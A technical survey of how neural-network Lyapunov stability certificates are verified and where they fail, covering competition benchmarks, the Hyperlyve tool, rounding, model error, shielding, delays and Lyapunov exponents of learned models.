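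Since 2025, the annual competition for neural-network verifiers has published results on a Lyapunov benchmark proposed by the α,β-CROWN team. The benchmark uses a drone that moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables. A small ReLU network approximates the drone's dynamics, so the verifiers don't have to handle sines or cosines. Each of the 80 instances covers a randomly chosen ring of states, c₁ < V < c₂, and the average time limit is 27 seconds.

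α,β-CROWN is the only tool with a result on this benchmark in the tables of *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). It solved all 80 instances, with proofs for 68 rings and counterexamples for the other 12. In 2025 its developers added a step that discards parts of the search region early, which cut the running time on neural Lyapunov functions by more than half.

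*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a second tool, Vibecheck, matched this result a year later. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak had built Vibecheck in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. NNV found nine of the counterexamples and PyRAT found eight, but neither proved anything about any of the rings.

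The benchmark measures verifiers and does not certify the drone. V cannot certify any sublevel set that contains a counterexample. The 68 proofs concern the network that approximates the drone's dynamics, and the drone may behave differently.

### Enumerating the linear pieces

Hyperlyve makes the problem easier by separating V from f. The candidate V = |x| + |y| is a ReLU network with four neurons, which output max(0, x), max(0, −x), max(0, y) and max(0, −y). Its creases lie along the axes and divide the box [−10, 10]² into four squares, and V is linear on each.

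A linear function on a polygon takes its lowest value at a corner, so checking the corners shows whether V is positive. In the upper right piece, V equals 0, 10, 10 and 20 at the four corners, and it is zero only at the origin. V has the same values at the corners of the other pieces.

To check the decrease condition, the verifier has to bound only f. The slope of V is constant on each piece, so V̇ is a fixed weighted sum of the components of f there. V̇ is negative everywhere except at the origin in the two lower pieces, but in the two upper pieces it is positive at some states, such as (3, 3), where it equals 3. Hyperlyve would return one counterexample from each upper piece.

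If V̇ is negative on every piece, including its edges, then V also decreases on the creases, where it has no slope. A state on a crease moves into one of the adjoining pieces or along its edge, and V changes at the rate for that piece.

Larger networks have far more pieces, and finding them is the main work. Hyperlyve starts in one piece, works out its sides, crosses each side into the neighbouring piece, and repeats this until it finds no new pieces. In a deep network, each piece from one layer splits further in the next layer, independently of its neighbours, so many processors can share the work. The tool listed the 6.4 million pieces of one network with eight inputs in under 16 minutes. Two competing programs failed to finish within an hour. On each piece, Hyperlyve checks the corners and then applies branch and bound to V̇, using small linear programs to tighten the bounds.

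Yarbrough and colleagues prove that checking positivity and checking decrease are both co-NP-complete. When the answer to a problem in co-NP is no, there is always short evidence for it, in this case a counterexample. The co-NP-complete problems are the hardest in co-NP, and unless P = NP, no algorithm solves every instance of one in polynomial time.

The proof that the decrease condition is hard to check starts from a known hard problem, deciding whether a quadratic function is zero or positive at some point of a polyhedron. It then constructs a V and an f for which V̇ is that function. Positivity is hard to check only because the pieces are hard to find, and the check is quick once all their corners are known. Even counting the pieces of a network with one hidden layer is at least as hard as any problem in NP.

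Checking a given candidate Lyapunov function is still easier than deciding stability. For polynomial systems, no algorithm can always decide stability (Korda's theorem), but Tarski's algorithm can in principle check any candidate that is a ReLU network.

### How the tools compare

Yarbrough and colleagues compared Hyperlyve with Fossil, LyZNet and Haoyu Li and colleagues' two-stage method from 2025, which uses α,β-CROWN. Each run had a one-hour limit. The tests included the polynomial example above on two boxes, one ten times as wide as the other, and an inverted pendulum with a neural-network controller. The Lorenz system is a three-variable model from atmospheric physics, set here so that it comes to rest. The robot arm has two joints and a neural-network controller. The epidemic model follows the infected share of the population at three to ten connected sites. Times are in seconds, averaged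 over successful runs.

| System | Dimensions | Fossil | LyZNet | Li and colleagues | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial example | 2 | 11.6 | 225 | 410 | 8.3 |
| Polynomial example, wide box | 2 | timeout | 175 | timeout | 19 |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 703 | 318 | 595 | 11 |
| Lorenz system | 3 | timeout | 251 | 425 | 43 |
| Robot arm | 4 | timeout | timeout | no usable result | 3,194 |
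| Epidemic | 3 | 2.62 | 150 | not run | 7.0 |
| Epidemic | 4 | 3.07 | timeout | not run | 6.3 |
| Epidemic | 5 | 112 | not run | not run | 10.3 |
| Epidemic | 6 | 111 (4 of 5 runs) | not run | not run | 8.3 |
| Epidemic | 7 | 642 (4 of 5 runs) | not run | not run | 13 |
| Epidemic | 8 | timeout | not run | not run | 30 |
| Epidemic | 9 | timeout | not run | not run | 17 |
| Epidemic | 10 | timeout | not run | not run | 77 |

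Hyperlyve is the fastest on every system except the two smallest epidemic models, and it ran without a graphics processor. But the comparison comes from its own developers, and the tools used networks of different sizes and types. They also did different tasks. LyZNet and the method of Li and colleagues looked for a region of attraction, while Fossil and Hyperlyve checked a given box. Some of the other tools can also design the controller, but Hyperlyve cannot.

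The ten-dimensional result is less impressive than it looks, because the epidemic model is unusually easy. Infected shares are never negative, so if infections die out exponentially, a weighted sum of the shares with suitable positive weights is a Lyapunov function. That sum is a single linear piece, and Hyperlyve's ten-dimensional function has only 107.

The robot arm is a harder test than the pendulum. It has four state variables instead of two (an arm with six joints would have twelve), and its equations contain products of sines, cosines and speeds. The total time rose from 11 seconds for the pendulum to 3,194 seconds, nearly an hour, for the arm. The arm's final V has 3,010 pieces, and checking it once takes 143 seconds, so most of the total must have been spent on training and on checking earlier candidates.

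Yarbrough and colleagues tested whether listing the pieces is worth the effort by also giving the finished functions to α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, each function as one large problem. Both tools ran out of time on the robot arm and on the epidemic models with seven or more sites. Hyperlyve took just over three seconds for each of those epidemics. On the Lorenz system, Vibecheck was faster, taking 8.4 seconds to Hyperlyve's 11.7.

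The difference was greatest for a robot-arm candidate that was almost valid. α,β-CROWN took 3,160 seconds to find a counterexample, and Hyperlyve took 13. Such cases are typical of the last rounds of the loop, when violations are rare and small. In early rounds, all the tools find a counterexample within seconds, but Hyperlyve goes on to collect more. For one early Lorenz candidate, it returned 221 counterexamples in 12 seconds, which gives the next round of training many more examples to learn from.

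### Where the trajectories go

Hyperlyve's certificate for a box proves that every trajectory from the box either enters a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium or leaves the box within a limited time. This is because V is bounded in the box and, outside that neighbourhood, falls at no less than some fixed rate. As the previous section showed, the certificate does not prove that every trajectory from the box converges.

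In the epidemic model, trajectories cannot leave the box, because an infected share always stays between 0 and 1. Certifying the box therefore shows that every outbreak shrinks almost to nothing. The robot arm can leave its box, which contains joint angles and speeds of up to π/8 in either direction. A joint at angle π/8 that is still turning outward leaves immediately, whatever the controller does, and the certificate does not cover what happens next.

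The remedy from the previous section, a sublevel set inside the box, takes almost no extra computation here. It requires the lowest value of V on the surface of the box. That value must occur at a corner of one of the pieces, and Hyperlyve has already computed all the corners.

### The hole around the equilibrium

All these tools leave out a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium, because V̇ is zero at the equilibrium and so close to zero nearby that numerical bounds cannot show it is negative. A tolerance like dReal's also makes this exclusion necessary, as does the margin that Richards and colleagues require at each sample.

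The size of this hole varies widely. Yarbrough and colleagues give its radius as about 0.01 for LyZNet, 10⁻⁴ for Fossil and 10⁻⁶ for Hyperlyve. The method of Li and colleagues leaves out a radius of about 0.1 after rescaling. Hyperlyve can use a smaller hole partly because it has to bound only f. The shape of V also helps, because near the equilibrium V̇ usually shrinks with the square of the distance if V is smooth, but only in proportion to the distance if V is made of linear pieces. At a distance of 10⁻⁶, the size of V̇ would be near 10⁻¹² for a smooth V and near 10⁻⁶ for a piecewise linear one.

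A check that leaves out a small region around the equilibrium cannot prove asymptotic stability on its own. For example, take the system ṙ = r(ρ² − r²), θ̇ = 1 in polar coordinates, with V = r². V decreases wherever r > ρ, so the check succeeds if ρ is smaller than the radius of that region. But the equilibrium is unstable, and the state ends up circling it at distance ρ. For a robot joint, a circle of radius 10⁻⁶ radians would not matter, but one of radius 0.01 radians might, because the joint would keep swinging about half a degree to either side.

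The local proof from the previous section, which uses a quadratic V from the Lyapunov equation, can close the gap around the origin. Bounds on the second derivatives of f show how far from the origin that V works. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos build the local proof into their candidate by choosing the matrix P so that V provably decreases in a neighbourhood of the origin, and they use dReal only outside it. If the local proof uses a different function from the main one, its sublevel set must be large enough to capture every trajectory that reaches the gap.

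### Rounding errors

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false statement, and complete if it eventually settles every case. Yarbrough and colleagues prove that Hyperlyve is both if branch and bound can run indefinitely. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but the program uses rounded numbers. It also treats a piece as empty if the largest ball that fits inside has a radius below a small tolerance, so it could skip a very thin piece.

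The competitions show that such details can change a verdict. In 2025 the organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another, because the machines rounded differently. They therefore scored the results twice, once exactly and once with a tolerance of one millionth. On a benchmark of networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples, 30 proofs by the tools NeuralSAT and CORA were accepted under exact scoring but counted as errors with the tolerance.

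Ladner and colleagues changed the rules for 2026 so that a counterexample overrides another tool's proof only if it violates the property with no tolerance when the organisers run the network in a fixed software environment. A counterexample that falls short of a violation by up to 0.0001 still earns points but does not count against the other tool. This makes the scoring reproducible, though the organisers' run also involves rounding.

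Some verifiers allow for rounding. PyRAT's developers state that its bounds remain valid under floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor, but PyRAT proved none of the Lyapunov rings. A simpler precaution is to require V̇ ≤ −ε instead of V̇ < 0, with ε well above any plausible rounding error. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos use such a margin in training. This stricter condition cannot hold all the way to the equilibrium, where V̇ is zero, so the check must also leave out a hole around that point. In the longer term, the competition's organisers want every verifier to back up its positive results with a proof that other software can check.

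## What happens to the proof when the model is wrong

A verifier proves only that V falls along the trajectories of the equations it is given, even if it makes no rounding errors. A robot arm has friction that nobody measured, carries loads that change, and wears out. If a network learned the equations from data, they are also somewhat wrong between the data points. Whether the conclusion still holds for the machine depends on the size of these errors relative to the rate at which V falls.

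### A small error in a simple equation

Suppose the model is ẋ = −x, with V = x², and the true system is ẋ = −x + d. We do not know d, which may vary over time, but we know that its size never exceeds 0.1. Along the true trajectories,

V̇ = −2x² + 2xd ≤ −2|x|(|x| − 0.1).

V decreases wherever |x| exceeds 0.1, so the state approaches the interval from −0.1 to 0.1 and cannot leave it once inside. But V may rise within the interval, so the proof no longer shows that the state converges to zero. A better choice of V would not help, because if d stays at 0.1, the true equilibrium is x = 0.1 and the state settles there.

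Where the error occurs also matters. If the error shrinks towards the equilibrium, so that |d| ≤ 0.1|x|, then V̇ ≤ −1.8x² and the state still converges to zero, though possibly more slowly. This condition holds only if the model's equilibrium is in exactly the right place, which is seldom true of a network fitted to noisy data.

An error can also shrink the region of attraction. In the earlier example ẋ = −x + x³, whose region runs from −1 to 1, an error of up to 0.1 means that V = x² is certain to fall only where |x| is between about 0.101 and 0.946, so a state that starts at 0.97 may escape. A constant error of 0.39 pushes every state out of the original region, so the guarantee no longer holds anywhere in it.

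### Input-to-state stability

Eduardo Sontag introduced the general form of this idea, input-to-state stability, in 1989. Grüne (2004), in *Quantitative Aspects of the Input–To–State–Stability Property*, writes it as an inequality that every trajectory must satisfy:

‖x(t)‖ ≤ max{β(‖x(0)‖, t), ρ(‖u‖∞)}.

Here u is the disturbance and ‖u‖∞ is the largest size it reaches. The function β tends to zero as time passes, so the effect of the starting state wears off. The function ρ satisfies ρ(0) = 0 and increases with the size of the disturbance, so a small disturbance can have only a small lasting effect. The example ẋ = −x + d satisfies the inequality with β(s, t) = 2se^(−t) and ρ(r) = 2r.

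We prove this property with a Lyapunov function by showing that V falls whenever the state is large compared with the disturbance, as it did above for |x| > |d|. In *Input to State Stability and Related Notions*, Sontag lets the disturbance be an estimation error or a tracking signal as well as a physical push, so the same inequality can cover a wrong model, a gust of wind and a noisy sensor.

A global stability proof for the undisturbed model implies input-to-state stability for linear systems, but not in general (Dashkovskiy, 2025, *Introduction to input-to-state stability*). The system ẋ = −x/(1 + x²) is a counterexample. V = x² decreases along trajectories everywhere except at zero, so every trajectory converges to zero, but the pull towards zero weakens at large distances. With a constant error of 0.1 added to the right-hand side, any state that starts above about 9.9 grows without bound.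 With an error of 0.01, the threshold is about 100.

### Models that are stable by construction

When the dynamics themselves are learned, we can build stability into the model and skip the verifier. Manek and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Stable Deep Dynamics Models*, train two networks together, an unrestricted model f̂ and a Lyapunov function V. The final model is

f(x) = f̂(x) − ∇V(x) · max(0, ∇V(x) · f̂(x) + αV(x)) / ‖∇V(x)‖².

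If V already falls at a rate of at least αV under f̂, the formula leaves the velocity unchanged. Otherwise it reduces the velocity's uphill component just enough to make V fall at that rate. V has its only minimum at the origin by design, because ∇V would be zero at any other minimum and the formula would divide by zero. Manek and Kolter prove that every trajectory of f converges exponentially to the origin for any bounded network weights, even before training.

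Tests of the method used simulated damped pendulums with several links. For an eight-link pendulum, the prediction error of an ordinary network kept growing over the simulation, while the stable model's error rose at first and then fell. This improvement comes partly from the stability guarantee, since two trajectories that both end at the origin must finish close together.

Later work extended the method. *Almost Surely Stable Deep Dynamics* (2021) covers discrete-time and random systems. *Data-Driven Control with Inherent Lyapunov Stability* (2023) also learns a controller and projects the model to be stable under it. Each theorem is about the model. It applies to the true system only if that system is also stable, and *Learning Stabilizable Deep Dynamics Models* (2022) states this as a premise.

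If the premise is false, the construction forces a bad fit. Suppose the true system is ẋ = x − x³, which has stable equilibria at −1 and 1 and an unstable one at 0, and f̂ has learned it perfectly. With V = x² and α = 1, the projection replaces f̂ with −0.5x wherever |x| is below about 1.22. At x = 0.5, the true state moves outward at 0.375, but the model's state moves inward at 0.25. The model loses both stable equilibria and converges to 0, which is unstable in the true system.

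Neither more data nor a different V can fix this. Every model of this type must move towards zero from any positive x, while the true velocity at x ≈ 0.58 is +0.385, so the error there is above 0.385. These models also cannot represent a walking robot's limit cycle or a frictionless pendulum, which never settles. Even for a damped pendulum, they cannot include the upright equilibrium, because V must be decreasing there.

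One remedy is to make a weaker assumption. *Learning Dynamics Models with Stable Invariant Sets* (2020) replaces the single equilibrium with a stable set of states, such as a limit cycle. *Exact Fixed-Point Constraints in Neural-ODEs* (2026) fixes only the position of a known equilibrium and learns its stability from the data. In one test, the true system had an unstable equilibrium with a limit cycle around it. The network matched the equilibrium exactly throughout training and still learned the cycle. This method gives no stability guarantee, so anyone who needs one has to use a verifier.

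### Transferring a certificate to the true system

A stability proof for a learned model can also hold for the true system if the Lyapunov function V decreases fast enough to offset the model's error. In *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees*, Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues (2022) first train a network φ to approximate the unknown dynamics f. They then train a controller and V on φ, and use the solver dReal to check that V̇ < −m for some positive margin m.

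If the slope of V never exceeds M, a velocity error of size e changes V̇ by at most Me. V therefore also falls for the true system as long as Me < m. It remains to bound e at states and inputs where there are no data. Suppose that every such point is within a distance δ of a sample. Between the point and the sample, the true dynamics change by at most K_f δ, where K_f is their Lipschitz constant, and the network changes by at most K_φ δ. At the sample itself the two differ by at most some measured amount η. The condition for transfer is then

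M(K_f δ + η + K_φ δ) < m.

One test system was a unicycle following a path, with a state made up of its distance from the path and its heading error. The values were K_f = 45, K_φ = 108, δ = 0.0001, η = 0.007 and M = 4.43. The error bound was 0.0223, and multiplying it by M gives 0.099, just below the margin of 0.1. If K_f had been 48 and the other values the same, the product would have exceeded 0.1 and the proof would have failed.

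So the result depends on K_f, which data alone cannot determine. Any two samples give a lower bound on K_f, but no finite number of samples rules out a steeper change between them. Zhou and colleagues assume K_f is known. For the unicycle, they calculated it from the derivatives of the true equations, which the method otherwise treats as unknown. An engineer with a real machine would have to get the bound from physical limits, such as those on mass, stiffness and motor torque. The method also assumes that the system's linear approximation at the equilibrium is known, and uses it to prove stability in the small region around the equilibrium that dReal cannot check.

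δ deserves as much scrutiny. The unicycle's states fill a disc of radius 0.8, and its control input ranges from −5 to 5. Based on volume alone, placing a sample within 0.0001 of every combination of state and input would take at least almost five trillion samples. Covering only the inputs that the final controller applies would still take at least 64 million. The team used nine million samples for the Van der Pol oscillator, which has two state variables and no input. They tested only low-dimensional systems and describe higher dimensions as an open problem.

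### Certificates that allow for disturbances

We can also decide in advance how much error to tolerate. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, study systems of the form ẋ = f(x, u) + Gd, where G determines which equations the disturbance d enters and a known function ε(x) limits its size. The worst disturbance at each state is the one that pushes V uphill fastest. They therefore require

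∇V · f + ‖∇V G‖ε(x) ≤ −ω(x),

where ω is positive away from the origin. The condition must hold at every state in the certified region that is at least a distance μ from the origin. It proves only that the state ends up in the smallest sublevel set of V that contains the ball of radius μ, and stays there.

Both V and the controller are networks whose layers limit how fast the output can change. This restricts what the networks can represent, but gives explicit bounds on the second and third derivatives of V. With these bounds, the verifier can settle much larger boxes at once, so it needs fewer splits. The table lists the six simulated systems and the time a graphics processor took to check the decrease condition for a two-layer V.

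| System | State variables | Disturbance allowed | Radius μ | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | Torque of up to 0.1 N m, plus light friction | 0.3 | 0.7 s |
| Unicycle | 2 | Turning-rate error of up to 0.1 per second | 0.2 | 1.9 s |
| Third-order test system | 3 | Up to 0.1 in one equation | 0.5 | 1.3 s |
| Cart with a pole | 4 | Friction of about 0.02 N | 0.05 | 13 s |
| Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | Wind acceleration of up to 0.003 m/s² | 0.12 | 8.4 min |
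| Factory arm | 8 | Vertical force of up to 0.025 N | 0.24 | 9.5 h |

The certified regions are larger than those of older methods. For the pendulum, the region covers 72% of the state space, compared with 23% for a standard linear controller and 29% for the method of Chang and colleagues. For the cart, it covers 5.4%, compared with 0.2% for the linear controller.

The tolerances are less impressive, particularly for the larger systems. The arm's certificate holds only if any extra force stays within 0.025 N, which is about the weight of a small coin (2.5 grams). The drone's allowance of 0.003 is about a seventh of the model error that Zhou and colleagues had to accept for a unicycle with two state variables. The comparison is rough because the systems and units differ, but a learned model of the drone would have to be extremely accurate to stay within that allowance. The pendulum could also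 keep leaning by 17 degrees without violating its certificate, although in simulation it did much better, coming within 0.05 of the origin after about ten seconds on average.

Wei and colleagues state that their method does not certify an unknown system. Someone must first bound the difference between the model and the real system. The guarantee is as strong as that bound, so a statistical bound gives only a statistical guarantee.

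### Shielding: correcting the controller as it runs

Lyapunov shielding applies the decrease condition while the robot is moving. Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026), in *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems*, add a learned policy to a classical adaptive controller for robot arms. The policy proposes a torque τ, and a filter checks it before it reaches the motors. Torque enters an arm's equations linearly, so V̇ = a + b · τ, where a and b depend only on the state. The requirement V̇ ≤ −αV then becomes b · τ ≤ c, with c = −a − αV, and the closest torque that satisfies it is

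τ_safe = τ − b · max(0, b · τ − c) / ‖b‖².

The shield applies Manek and Kolter's projection to the torque, so it changes how the arm moves rather than what the model predicts. But when b = 0, torque has no effect on V, so the shield works only if V is already falling fast enough by itself.

The method calculates c with a learned model of the arm. To allow for the model's error, the robust version lowers c by L_V δ, where L_V bounds the slope of V and δ now bounds that error. If both bounds are right, V also decreases for the true arm. Cirrincione and Fagiolini acknowledge that they estimated both bounds from experiments. The theorem needs the largest error anywhere in the region, but training measures only the average error.

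They tested the shield on a simulated two-joint arm, with payloads from 0 to 1.5 kg and two levels of friction. At 0.4 kg, the centre of the training distribution, the shield without a margin reduced tracking error by 41% under normal friction and 24% under high friction, relative to the classical controller alone. With a margin of 0.5, the error was higher than the classical controller's, by 6% under normal friction and 13% under high friction. Even that margin may be far too small for a proof, because it covers a model error of less than 0.001 if V is as steep as their conservative estimate of L_V = 600.

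Away from 0.4 kg, the learned controller was mostly worse than the classical one. From 0.8 kg upward, its error was 23% to 39% higher. With no payload and normal friction, its error reached 22.1 radians, about three and a half turns, against 0.5 for the classical controller. Cirrincione and Fagiolini trace this to states where b is close to zero, where the formula divides by a tiny number and turns small numerical errors into large torques. Ignoring the shield at these states reduced the instability but did not remove it, so the policy probably contributed too. The theorem assumes the shield is exact, so it does not cover this kind of numerical failure.

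### Sensors and delays

Most of these proofs also assume that the controller receives the exact full state and acts on it without delay. Suppose we control ẋ = u with u = −x, which gives the stable system from the start of this section. If the sensor reads 0.1 too high, the controller applies u = −(x + 0.1) and the state settles at −0.1. The sensor then reads zero, so V computed from its readings falls to zero as the proof predicts.

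Delay can do more damage, because it can make a stable system unstable. If the controller acts on a reading that is T seconds old, the system becomes ẋ(t) = −kx(t − T), where k is the strength of the correction. Without delay, V = x² proves stability for every positive k, and a larger k gives faster convergence. With delay, the system is stable only if kT < π/2. A controller with k = 10 therefore oscillates with growing amplitude once the delay exceeds about 0.16 seconds. The delay-free proof doesn't reveal this risk, and it makes a larger k look better. A valid proof would have to include the recent past in the state, which requires a different kind of Lyapunov function.

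### Reliable convergence to the wrong target

Suppose a robot should put cups on a shelf, but its controller brings the gripper to a point q, 20 cm to the left of the shelf. The function V = ‖x − q‖² can satisfy every Lyapunov condition, and a verifier will certify it. The tools in the previous section all begin by moving the equilibrium to the origin, and after that the equations contain no information about where the shelf is. A stronger certificate, with a larger region of attraction, makes the problem worse because more starting positions lead to the wrong place. If someone pushes the gripper towards the shelf, it returns to q.

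When a person types in the target's coordinates, a wrong q is a fault in the specification. The proof establishes only convergence to q, and choosing q is a separate job. The certificate also makes the mistake easier to find. If the model error is within its bound, every trajectory in the region ends near the same point, so an engineer can run the gripper once and measure how far from the target it comes to rest.

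The reply is weaker when nobody wrote the target down. In learning from demonstration, the endpoint may come from where the demonstrators stopped. If they usually stopped short of the shelf, the error is in the data, and there is no written specification to correct.

Changing the specification may also leave the behaviour unchanged. Cirrincione and Fagiolini saw this in simulations of a seven-joint arm. When they resumed training from a partly trained policy and certificate under nine variants of the reward and test conditions, the tracking error always ended between 0.178 and 0.186 radians, and the shield overrode the policy on about 70% of steps. With another reward, training everything from scratch gave an error of 0.165 radians and overrides on 36% of steps, but resuming from the old checkpoint gave 0.178 radians and 71%. Their explanation is that the certificate adapts to whichever policy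 produced its training data, and the shield then resists departures from that policy. They recommend retraining the certificate from scratch whenever the task changes.

The arm still followed its intended path in these runs, so the target was not wrong. But a certificate trained around a wrong target could resist correction in the same way.

A correct specification does not guarantee the right result. If a robot placing a cup on a shelf locates its gripper and the shelf with cameras, and the shelf camera is off by 20 cm, the target is correct in the robot's coordinates and the proof of convergence is valid, but the cup ends up on the floor.

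## Lyapunov exponents as a measure of sensitivity

A Lyapunov exponent is the average exponential rate at which neighbouring trajectories separate or approach each other. Researchers usually estimate it by following particular trajectories, which they can do even for systems too large for any verifier. However, the estimate proves nothing about states that nobody simulated, whereas a verified Lyapunov function proves something about every trajectory that starts in a region.

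### Definition and a worked example

Suppose two trajectories start a tiny distance d₀ apart and are a distance d(t) apart at time t. Krishnamoorthy and Thompson (2026), in *A Stable Measure of Chaos in Dynamical Systems using Persistent Homology*, define the maximal exponent as

λ = lim_(t→∞) lim_(d₀→0) (1/t) ln(d(t)/d₀).

We take the limit d₀ → 0 first because trajectories in a bounded region cannot keep separating forever. If λ is positive, small errors grow roughly like e^(λt) until they are as large as the region. Chaos usually means bounded motion with a positive exponent.

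The logistic map x → 4x(1 − x), which keeps x between 0 and 1, is one of the few chaotic systems whose Lyapunov exponent we can work out by hand. Writing x = sin²θ turns the map into θ → 2θ, because 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²2θ. Every step doubles the error in θ, so the exponent is ln 2, or about 0.69 per step. After 20 steps, an error of one millionth in θ has grown by a factor of 2²⁰ to about 1.05, and the forecast is useless. Measuring the starting value a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten steps.

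### The full spectrum

A system with n state variables has n Lyapunov exponents. A tiny ball of starting states becomes an ellipsoid as the system evolves, and each exponent is the long-run growth rate of one of the ellipsoid's axes. *Invariance of Lyapunov exponents and Lyapunov dimension for regular and irregular linearizations* (Kuznetsov, Alexeeva and Leonov, 2014) gives this definition in terms of singular values, which are the lengths of those axes. With its standard parameters, the Lorenz system has exponents of about 0.9, 0 and −14.5. The zero exponent corresponds to the direction of motion, because two states a moment apart on the same trajectory neither separate nor approach each other on average.

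To compute the spectrum, we need the Jacobian Jₖ at each step k, the matrix of partial derivatives that carries a tiny displacement at one step to the next. Simply multiplying the Jacobians together fails. All the columns of the product swing towards the fastest-growing direction, and rounding errors swamp the rest. The standard algorithm therefore starts with n perpendicular unit vectors, the columns of Q₀ = I, and makes them perpendicular again after every step by factoring

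JₖQₖ = Qₖ₊₁Rₖ₊₁.

The columns of Qₖ₊₁ are again perpendicular unit vectors. Rₖ₊₁ is upper triangular, and its positive diagonal entries give the stretching in each direction during that step. After N steps of length Δt, the estimate of the i-th exponent is

λᵢ ≈ (1/(NΔt)) Σ ln (Rₖ)ᵢᵢ.

The sum of the exponents must equal the average rate at which volumes grow, so it can be used to check the computed exponents. For the Lorenz system that rate is exactly −(10 + 1 + 8/3), or about −13.7.

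### Finite-time exponents

No computation reaches the limit t → ∞. Stopping after a time T gives a finite-time exponent, which depends on the starting state. In the logistic map, the distance between a trajectory starting at 0.4 and a nearby one is multiplied by about 0.8 in the first step and 3.68 in the second. The exponent is therefore −0.22 over one step and 0.54 over two.

This dependence on the starting state can be useful. In the example of the pendulum in molasses, two states on either side of the upright position end up a full turn apart, so a map of finite-time exponents has a ridge along the boundary between their regions of attraction. Specialists in fluid flow call such ridges Lagrangian coherent structures. *Finite Time Lyapunov Exponent Analysis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses them to study agents steering towards a goal through a moving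 fluid. Structures found by running time forwards repel nearby trajectories, and those found by running it backwards attract them.

Whether a ridge appears can depend on T. For the robot and the pillar, a ridge separates the starts that lead left from those that lead right if T ends while the robot is still passing the pillar. If T is long enough for both neighbouring trajectories to reach the door, a calculation on a grid may miss the ridge. Errors in the model also affect the ridges. *Persistence and Robustness of Lagrangian Coherent Structures* notes that ridges computed from ocean forecasts inherit the forecasts' uncertainty.

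### Ridges around trained agents

*A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification* (Nasir and Zenati, 2025) applies finite-time exponents to agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). After training, the agent's policy and its environment form a discrete-time system. Nasir and Zenati hypothesize that a safe agent creates ridges of high exponents around obstacles, and that a robust one has a single strong attractor at the goal.

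They trained an agent in three small grid worlds and computed three scores. Mean boundary repulsion is the average finite-time exponent over the cells next to an obstacle. ASAS compares the number of simulated trajectories that accumulate at significant peaks outside the goal with the number that accumulate at the goal. To compute TASAS, they restarted the agent from each of those peaks and discounted the peaks from which it still reached the goal.

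| Grid world | Training episodes | Mean boundary repulsion | ASAS | TASAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple wall | 0 | 0.004 | 21.1 | 21.0 |
| Simple wall | 1,200 | 0.099 | 0.44 | 0.054 |
| Scattered blocks | 0 | 0.085 | 516 | 516 |
| Scattered blocks | 1,200 | 0.081 | 0.83 | 0.055 |
| U-shaped trap | 0 | 0.010 | 82.6 | 82.6 |
| U-shaped trap | 1,200 | 0.091 | 1.23 | 0.073 |

The trap scores fell sharply in all three worlds. The repulsion score is less convincing, because among the scattered blocks the untrained agent scored slightly higher than the trained one. A high exponent beside a wall means that neighbouring trajectories diverge there, but not that they move away from the wall. The interpretation of small TASAS values is also unclear, since Nasir and Zenati take 0.054 as evidence that the simple wall has no persistent traps, but 0.055 as evidence of a minor trap among the blocks.

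They then examined three ready-made policies for standard control tasks. Both trap scores, ASAS and TASAS, were zero for a car that must rock its way out of a valley and for a pendulum balanced upright. For a lunar lander, both were 3.9, so none of the restarts from the peaks reached the landing pad. That is good evidence of a fault, although the map covered only a two-dimensional slice of an eight-dimensional state space. But both scores come from counting where simulated trajectories end, not from Lyapunov exponents.

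The only formal guarantee is for the pendulum. If σ is the largest T-step exponent in a convex region, two trajectories that start there a distance d apart are at most e^(σT) · d apart after T steps. Nasir and Zenati found σ ≈ 0.716 for T = 20 within a radius of 1.6 around the upright position, so e^(σT) is about 1.65 million. The bound therefore guarantees a final separation below 0.05 only if the initial separation is below about 3 × 10⁻⁸.

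The inequality is a theorem, but its σ must hold for every state in the region, and 0.716 is only the largest value at the computed points. A proof would need to bound the values between those points, as with the samples in earlier sections. Even then, it would only limit how far apart two trajectories can be after 20 steps. It would not show that either trajectory reaches the upright position.

### Learned models of chaotic systems

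Exponents also provide a test for surrogates, which are fast learned models that stand in for a slow simulation or an unknown system. No surrogate of a chaotic system can match the true trajectory for long. *The Dynamic-Probabilistic Consistency Gap in Chaotic Surrogate Modeling* (2026) therefore requires a surrogate to reproduce the attractor's shape, the exponents and the invariant measure (the share of time the system spends in each part of the attractor). *Data-Driven Performance Measures using Global Properties of Attractors for Black-Box Surrogate Models* (2025) adds that the usual scores (mean square error and how long a forecast stays accurate) cannot show whether a surrogate has the right attractor.

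Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024), in *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, trained networks on 10,000 points from the Lorenz system. One network's average error in the velocity was below 5% on unseen points, but its trajectory left the two-lobed Lorenz attractor. Its positive Lyapunov exponent was close to the true value of 0.9, but its negative exponent was far from the true value of −14.5.

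A learned map can have accurate values but inaccurate Lyapunov exponents, because the exponents depend on the map's slopes. Suppose the true map is x → 0.5x and the learned map is x → 0.5x + 0.001 sin(1000x). The learned map is always within 0.001 of the true map, but its slope at zero is 1.5 instead of 0.5. This makes zero unstable, and the state settles at about 0.0019 or −0.0019, where the exponent is −1.71 instead of the true map's −0.69. In a chaotic system, such errors can also carry the model to states that its training data didn't cover.

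When Park and colleagues trained the networks to match the Jacobian as well, the error in the Lorenz exponents fell from 9.7 to 0.012 for a plain network and from 22 to 0.05 for a Fourier neural operator. They repeated the comparison on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a chaotic model with 127 variables after discretisation. Ordinary training reproduced 2 of the first 64 exponents to within 10%, and Jacobian training reproduced more than half.

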